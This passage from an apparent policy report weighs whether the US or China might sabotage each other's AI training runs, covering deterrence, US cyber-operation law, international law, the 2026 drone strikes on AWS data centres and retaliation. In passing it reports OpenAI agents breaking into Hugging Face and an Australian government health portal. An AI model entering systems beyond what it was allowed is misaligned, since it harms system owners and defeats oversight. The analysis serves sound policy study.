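fall in the chance of domination × harm of domination > rise in the chance of war × harm of war

Leaders who consider domination and war equally bad need to compare only their probabilities. If Beijing saw a 5 per cent chance that American AI would lead to domination and expected sabotage to reduce it to 4 per cent, sabotage would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of war by less than one percentage point. If an American lab had visibly automated its research, Beijing might put the chance of domination at 60 per cent and expect sabotage to halve it. Sabotage would then be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of war by almost 30 points. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same government could reject sabotage one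 year and choose it the next.

Rendall and colleagues make a similar judgement without numbers. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if its rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly.

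Opinions differ widely on how likely the race for advanced AI is to lead to a preventive attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that could push states towards one. Patell and Guest place this paper at the low end of the range of opinion and the work of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The episode is evidence that American leaders would consider sabotage but not carry it out. A nuclear bomb was also a much more obvious threat than an AI model still in training.

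The argument is strongest for covert sabotage, which is less dangerous than an air strike. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some cyberattacks on training to leave few signs of intrusion and cause little diplomatic damage. Wildeford and Delaney object that even a cyberattack could escalate, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. Any president seems very unlikely to use nuclear weapons over a spoiled training run. A milder response, such as sabotage in return, is more plausible and could still make the attacker regret the operation.

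Governments would also have to justify sabotage, because training a large model is currently a normal commercial activity and attacking a company's data centre is not. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as more officials understand the danger, and they point out that mutual nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but a government that attacked before they did would look like the aggressor, and it could not easily prove that a foreign company had been about to take over the world.

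### Whether the threat would restrain the leader

Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that halts its project under threat of sabotage loses the project, just as it would if the sabotage succeeded. If it continues, it has some chance of success. A threat that endangers only the project therefore gives a determined leader little reason to stop.

Deterrence theory distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that an action will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will be worse off even if the action succeeds. MIRI argues that sabotage that only delays a project is weak denial, so a rival facing a determined leader would probably have to threaten punishment as well, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This would make escalation much more likely.

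Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the leader continues. It could steer the leader away from the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated research, and force it to spend money and time on protection. If the leader kept fortifying its project and refused to negotiate, its rival would learn that the leader's intentions were hostile. This reply defends the threat as a way to slow AI development, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect peace, because a leader might fortify its data centres out of fear and its rival might then take this as proof of hostility.

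Wildeford and Delaney list features that make nuclear deterrence work and that MAIM lacks or may lack, including a clear red line, a visible attack, a known attacker and near-certain destruction in return. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unfair because nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. They add that a leader can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

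That is true, but the leader has to know that sabotage happens and that it works. A lab that mistakes an attack for a hardware fault will not be deterred by it. The covert methods that carry the least risk for the attacker are therefore the least useful as a warning. An agency might still use them to slow the rival down without deterring it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how the prospect of sabotage might change a leader's choice. Two states each decide whether to race towards AGI. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one state, and only their order matters.

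| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race, usual view | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back, usual view | 3 | 0 |
| Race, revised view | 3 | 1 |
| Hold back, revised view | 3 | 0 |

On the usual view, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the revised numbers, which account for the dangers of a race and the chance that theft or sabotage will wipe out the winner's lead, racing no longer has an advantage if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. The prospect of sabotage can therefore support restraint between states that expect restraint from each other, but it does little to restrain a state that is convinced its rival is already racing. The researchers also warn that deterrence fails if an important decision-maker does not understand or believe the threat, and American AI projects have many decision-makers, most of them in private companies.

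#### Alternatives proposed in 2026

More recent work looks for ways to make an attack less attractive without threatening one. Patell and Guest use a signalling model to study how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. In their model, a promise reassures rivals only if the United States would lose more by breaking it than even an aggressive American government would gain from domination. Otherwise an aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it had the advantage, and break it.

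An American promise not to dominate rivals might not be credible, for two reasons. Superintelligence could make the gains from breaking the promise so large that the loss of reputation would not matter, and the next president might not share the intentions of the one who made it. One speculative remedy is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But rivals may need less reassurance if they are unsure that domination is possible.

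Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer to make the United States resilient enough to withstand hostile uses of AI without needing to win the race or slow it. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. MIRI would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see these activities more easily, but the states involved would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

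These proposals mainly address attacks on American projects, since most of the literature assumes that the United States is ahead. None of them recommends that the United States covertly damage Chinese training runs.

### When the United States would have a motive

Under MAIM, the country that is behind has the strongest reason for sabotage, because it faces domination. In late 2026 that country is China. Wildeford and Delaney treat China as the likely attacker, though they add that much of the same logic would apply if the United States lost its lead. China could also narrow the gap by stealing an American model. The United States would gain little from stealing a weaker Chinese one, so sabotage would be its only covert way to widen the gap.

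#### If China were about to overtake

The United States would have the follower's motive for sabotage if a Chinese lab were about to move ahead, especially if that lab was about to automate its research. Nothing public suggests that this is close. If American labs stay ahead, they will probably automate their research before Chinese labs do, and Beijing would then be the one with an urgent reason for sabotage.

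American officials could wrongly conclude that a secret Chinese project was much further along than the published models, and they might then act on a threat that did not exist. This danger is greater for the United States than for China, because American agencies have a harder time finding out what Chinese labs are doing than Chinese agencies have with American labs.

#### If a Chinese project seemed unsafe

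The United States would have a reason to sabotage a Chinese project that might escape its makers' control, even if China was behind. It would have to judge that the project was dangerous, that damaging it would make the world safer, and that a warning would not be enough. The last two judgements are doubtful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses a formal model of two states choosing between racing and pausing. The leading state may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the trailing state is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The model does not include sabotage, but its logic suggests that sabotage could backfire, because a Chinese lab that lost two months to an attack would be further behind and might test less to make up the time.

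After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials would also find it awkward to justify sabotage by claiming that Chinese AI was uniquely reckless. China could use the same argument to claim a right to sabotage OpenAI.

#### If the United States wanted a longer lead

Extending the American lead in AI is the motive for sabotage that best fits current US policy, but MAIM does not justify sabotage for that purpose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat slowing competitors and removing limits on its own development as the two main priorities of a state racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". MIRI also thinks the United States has reasons to be the aggressor, since it may want to use AI to defend Western values against a rising China.

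Under MAIM, a leader that sabotaged its rival to get further ahead would be making the kind of bid for dominance that the rival is supposed to prevent, so the theory does not support such an attack. A leader still has a motive to extend its lead, but export controls already serve that aim.

The leader also has more to lose from an exchange of attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most frontier labs as remarkably lax, and according to the AI Frontiers article, China can spy on Western labs more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones. If American sabotage delayed the best Chinese labs by one month and China responded by delaying the best American labs by two, a seven-month American lead would shrink to six months.

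An attack could also push China to race to superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues conclude it does not yet appear bent on doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that races can convince its opponent that racing is necessary. If Beijing discovered that Washington had sabotaged a Chinese training run, officials who wanted a large, secret and heavily protected state project would have a much stronger case. Such a project would be harder for the United States to see and sabotage than today's commercial labs.

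## Physical attack, US legal authority and Chinese retaliation

A president could order the sabotage of a Chinese training run under existing law, either as a covert action or as a military cyber operation. The government could keep either secret if it told certain members of Congress. International law also limits such operations, but states disagree about what those limits are. China could retaliate in ways that would harm the United States far more than delaying a model would help it.

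### Covert action

Before a covert action, the president must make a finding that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The statute, published by GovInfo, requires the finding to be in writing unless the United States has to act immediately, in which case the president has 48 hours to write it down, according to PolicyRisk's *Presidential Approval and Reporting of Covert Actions*. A finding cannot approve past actions, and no agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding.

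The president normally has to inform the intelligence committees of both houses before the operation starts, but in exceptional cases can limit notice to eight congressional leaders. Neither the committees nor the leaders can veto the operation, although Congress can later refuse to fund it. The law bars a finding from authorising a breach of the Constitution or a US statute, but not a breach of international law.

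A finding must also state whether anyone outside the government's control will play a significant part. This rule does not cover contractors, so an AI lab that helped under a government contract would not have to appear as an outside party.

The CIA may already have some of the authority it would need. In 2020 Yahoo News reported, citing former officials, that a finding President Trump signed in 2018 gave the agency much more freedom to conduct cyberattacks and named China. Reuters reported in 2024 that in 2019 Trump had also authorised a secret CIA influence campaign on Chinese social media. Neither report mentions AI, and it is not publicly known whether the 2018 finding is still in force.

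### Military cyber operations

The armed forces can act without a finding. US Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (2021) allows the defence secretary, when properly authorised, to conduct secret cyber operations to defend the United States and its allies, even where there is no fighting. It classifies these operations as "traditional military activity", which the covert action law exempts.

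Congress added that classification in 2018 to settle an argument inside the government. According to *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA* (Chesney, 2018), some officials had apparently insisted that deniable operations outside combat zones needed a finding, so the Pentagon had limited itself to operations it could have carried out openly.

The purpose of the operation still has to be defensive, but the law leaves room for interpretation. An earlier provision, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2018), lets the military conduct offensive cyber operations at the president's direction to defend "our Nation, Allies and interests". A government lawyer could argue that the American lead in AI is one of those interests. That argument would be easier to make about a Chinese model built for military hacking than about a commercial chatbot.

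Section 1642 of the 2019 defence authorisation act is narrower. It applies only if the president and defence secretary determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the US government or people. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, may then take "appropriate and proportional action" in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat and deter those attacks.

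Chinese hacking of American infrastructure could plausibly meet the first condition. Sabotaging a commercial lab's training run in response is harder to justify under the section, because it would not disrupt or defeat a hacking campaign run by someone else. The government would have to claim that the sabotage deterred the hackers' superiors, but it could not deter anyone if China never noticed it. The section would fit better if the hackers were using the lab's model or computers.

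| Route | Who approves it | Main condition | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | President | Necessary for foreign policy and important to national security | Intelligence committees or eight leaders, normally beforehand |
| Secret military cyber operation | President or defence secretary | Defence of the United States or its allies | Armed services committees, within 48 hours and in quarterly briefings |
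| Section 1642 | President and defence secretary | A campaign of cyberattacks by one of four named states | The same, plus quarterly reports on Cyber Command's actions |

The 48-hour notice applies to operations meant to have an effect outside combat zones. Chesney points out that the government does not have to make either this notice or the quarterly reports public. Since December 2019 the defence secretary has also had to tell the armed services committees within 15 days of the president delegating new cyber powers, and to list the countries where the military may use an approved plan.

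### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Congress has left these powers largely unchanged. The defence act for 2026 bars the Pentagon from spending money to change the authorities of Cyber Command's commander, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The national cyber strategy of March 2026 promises a more aggressive approach but does not name China or any other adversary, Insurance Journal (2026) reports.

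The bigger change came in August, when a presidential memorandum, *EXPANDING CAPABILITIES TO COMBAT TRANSNATIONAL CYBER-ENABLED CRIME* (2026), created a programme in which vetted American companies break into the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The companies may manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems and data, which would include corrupting a training run. Officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve each operation in writing, and cannot approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force.

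The memorandum defines a target as any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans, but excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. It tells officials to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Anthropic says that distillers have used stolen credit cards and login details. On a literal reading, a private Chinese lab that did this could count as a target. But nothing in the memorandum suggests that the White House intended this. Its stated concern is fraud and other schemes against American citizens. The programme's directors would also have to consult the State Department and the intelligence agencies first.

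Congress is considering a similar step for the military. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill includes a pilot programme in which contractors would conduct "cyber access operations" under Cyber Command, according to Isenberg's *Senate FY27 NDAA Opens Door to Contractor Cyber Operations* (2026). MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, but both houses still had to agree on a final text.

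### Where states disagree about international law

No treaty deals specifically with sabotaging an AI model. States apply general rules to cyberattacks, and they disagree about some of the most important ones.

States disagree most about sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. China holds that sovereignty extends to the networks on its territory and that other states must not interfere with them. France said in 2019 that a cyberattack by another state on French systems breaches French sovereignty. But Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. The Pentagon's chief lawyer took a similar view in 2020, saying that not every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace is unlawful.

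All these states accept the rule of non-intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic policy. They disagree about what counts as coercion. On a narrow view, an act is coercive only if it puts pressure on the victim's government to change a decision. On a broader view, which Britain moved towards in 2022, depriving a state of control over such a matter may be enough.

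The United Nations Charter also prohibits the use of force. The US State Department's legal adviser said in 2012 that a cyberattack would probably count as force if it directly caused death, injury or significant destruction. France and the Netherlands do not rule out that a cyberattack could count as force without causing physical damage. The Dutch government gave an attack that causes very serious economic harm as a possible example.

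### Three cases

A secretly corrupted run is the hardest case to classify. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by an international group of experts, treats physical damage and a system's loss of function as violations of sovereignty, but the experts could not agree about lesser effects, such as altered data. In a corrupted run, the cluster keeps working and only the model's weights are wrong. China could call this a breach of its sovereignty, and Washington could answer that no such rule exists. Coercion would be difficult to show, since a secret error does not pressure Beijing to decide anything.

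Disabling a cluster for a month would strengthen China's claim that the attack violated its sovereignty. The attack might also count as intervention if the cluster was central to a national AI programme. It would probably not be a use of force if the attackers had only locked or erased the software, because a month's delay at one lab would fall far short of a national economic disaster. Permanently damaging the chips or the cooling system would be more serious. The first edition of the Tallinn Manual classified Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges, as a use of force.

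Destroying a data centre would be a use of force whether the attacker used a missile or caused a fire by hacking. It would be lawful only in self-defence or with the approval of the UN Security Council, which China could veto. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotaging a bid for dominance as self-defence, but existing law generally requires an armed attack that has happened or is imminent. A model in training would not meet that test unless someone was about to use it in an attack.

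| Rule | Corrupted run | Cluster disabled for a month | Destroyed data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Breach in China's view, disputed by others | Probably a breach, if the rule exists | Breach |
| Non-intervention | Doubtful | Possible | Likely |
| Use of force | Very unlikely | Unlikely without physical damage | Yes |

Most states distinguish armed attacks from less grave uses of force, and allow self-defence only against armed attacks. The United States has long argued that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. By the United States' own standard, China could respond with force even to a fairly small destructive operation.

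The United States might instead call its sabotage a countermeasure. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take only against a state that has broken international law, to make it stop. They must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible where possible.

Distillation would be a weak basis for a countermeasure. The US agencies say the Chinese government probably knew about it, but a state is normally responsible for a company's acts only if it instructed, directed or controlled them. It is also unclear whether breaking an American company's terms of service would put China in breach of international law. Chinese state hacking would be a stronger basis, but the United States would have to explain how sabotaging a private lab's model would make the hacking stop.

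### The data centres hit in the Gulf

The best evidence about physical attack comes from Iranian drone strikes on data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran sent drones against targets in the Gulf the next day. Drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly, and one that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AWS reported structural damage and loss of power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

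AWS divides each region into at least three zones, which are separate groups of data centres. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates, while the third kept running with some problems (Goel, 2026, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*). AWS first estimated that fully restoring power and connections would take at least a day (The National, 3 March 2026, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*).

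The damage turned out to be much worse. On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS had also effectively taken its Bahrain region offline because several zones were damaged. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports permanent losses for customers in both countries. AWS gave no recovery date. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Emirates are considering building data centres underground.

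Customers who had copies in another region could move their work there. A lab with checkpoints elsewhere would also keep its model, but would find it harder to replace the cluster. If a lab lost its only cluster halfway through a 100-day run and had to wait 198 days for repairs, the run would take 298 days.

AI data centres also tend to be much larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that a gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs at least $50 billion. Typical data centres have guards, fences and cameras to stop intruders, but these offer no protection from drones or missiles.

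An attacker may be able to disable a data centre without a missile. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, an American company that advises the US government on AI security, published *America's Superintelligence Project*, which warns that US data centres are vulnerable to sabotage. According to TIME's account of the report, one such attack, costing as little as $20,000, could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Gladstone removed the details before publication, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. But AWS has already spent six months on repairs, which makes it more credible that a fairly cheap attack could cause such a long outage.

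The report also notes that many replacement parts for American data centres, such as transformers and generators, come from China. Beijing could prolong an outage by delaying deliveries. China could more easily replace such parts in its own data centres, but would struggle to replace destroyed Nvidia chips.

### Why a strike on mainland China would be different

Iran attacked American-owned buildings in the Gulf after the United States began bombing Iran, but a US strike on a data centre in mainland China would start a war, or at least give China a legal and political reason to fight one. China has about 600 nuclear warheads by the Pentagon's recent estimates, and its conventional missiles can reach American bases across the western Pacific.

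Even while fighting Chinese troops in Korea, the United States did not openly bomb mainland China. President Truman rejected General Douglas MacArthur's calls to extend the war into China, partly because he feared a wider conflict with the Soviet Union.

An accidental US attack outside China caused a serious crisis in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government apologised, blamed outdated maps and paid compensation. Crowds still attacked US diplomatic buildings in China, and the Chinese government suspended military contacts and talks on human rights. The US government could not excuse a deliberate strike on a Chinese company's staff as a mistake.

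A strike might also fail if copies of the checkpoints survived elsewhere, and it would leave other labs unharmed. Some Chinese labs train in South-east Asia, where bombing a rented cluster would mean attacking a third country. The United States can cut off many of those clusters through its export rules instead.

A physical strike would also face more domestic opposition than a secret cyber operation. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days, or in some cases 90, unless Congress approves. Presidents of both parties have interpreted these limits loosely, but the public would still know about the strike.

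### How China could answer

China has already prepared to disrupt American infrastructure. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems and kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing for disruptive attacks in a crisis, because many of the systems held little worth spying on. The intruders stayed in the network of a small Massachusetts utility for more than 300 days.

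The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly admitted the intrusions at a secret meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took this as a warning over Taiwan. Beijing might keep its access for a war rather than use it to retaliate for a corrupted model, because an attack would lead American operators to search their systems. It would have more reason to use the access if the United States destroyed a Chinese data centre. Cutting power in the United States would also interrupt American training runs.

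#### Grid equipment

US officials also fear that Chinese-made equipment could give Beijing a way to cause power cuts without hacking in. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, and in some batteries. Such a device could in theory let an outsider bypass the operator's firewall. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices were found. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a distortion of China's achievements.

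An earlier investigation was no more conclusive. In 2019 federal officials diverted a large Chinese-made transformer bound for a Colorado substation to a national laboratory, but they have never published the laboratory's findings. Neither government has released a technical report, so the public evidence against Chinese equipment has the same weakness as China's accusation against Nvidia's H20. Chinese manufacturers, like Nvidia, could also lose foreign customers if their products were found to be compromised.

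If the fear is justified, damage to equipment would matter more than a brief power cut. A large transformer can take more than two years to replace, and Chinese factories make many of them.

#### Minerals and companies

Beijing could also respond openly, with little risk of war, by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. After it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals in April 2025, magnet shortages forced some carmakers abroad to pause production. In October 2025 it announced wider controls, including case-by-case review of rare earth exports intended for advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. The following month it suspended the wider controls for a year under a trade truce.

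After the US and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, their governments were still working on American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. If China restricted these exports again, it would hurt many American companies besides the lab or agency responsible for the sabotage. Chinese exporters would also lose sales, and other countries would have more reason to build their own refineries.

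China has little commercial leverage over American AI labs, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, but it could punish other companies. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker, after a security review that the US government called baseless. It can also open antitrust cases, as it did against Nvidia in 2024, or stop foreign employees from leaving the country. Such measures might suit China if it suspected sabotage but could not prove it, because regulators can give another reason for acting.

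#### Sabotage in return

China could also respond by sabotaging American training runs with the same methods, including intruders, recruited staff and poisoned data. In the defence act for 2026, Congress ordered the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

Covert sabotage of American AI projects is perhaps the Chinese response that would best match the original attack. It would harm the American AI industry directly, and China could deny it as easily as the United States had denied its own sabotage. Each side might then blame ordinary failures on the other. If an American lab received a faulty batch of chips, for example, the US government might mistake the fault for Chinese sabotage and retaliate.

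### The AI dialogue and incident channel

The two governments have started working on a way to talk about AI emergencies. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, but the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries still agreed later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos revived the talks in 2026.

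During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and Beijing calls it AI. The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November.

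The White House text does not say what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agencies will run it, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. On 10 or 11 November, he said the dialogue was under way and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the channel was still being developed on 12 November.

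The published terms don't mention sabotage of training runs. Neither government has promised not to attack the other's labs, and neither has to report its own operations. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says incidents could include deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents. If the governments adopted her broader definition, China could use the channel to ask about an AI-assisted break-in at one of its labs. Sabotage of a run without the use of AI might still not count as an incident.

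The channel would be most useful for accidents that look like sabotage. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent entering computers in the other country without permission. An OpenAI agent has already entered computers abroad in this way, breaching a government health data portal in Australia, according to the Australian government. If a similar agent entered a Chinese training cluster, a quick warning and the agent's logs might persuade Beijing that nobody had sent it.

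Both governments would first need to learn about the accident themselves. Triolo said they would need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other.
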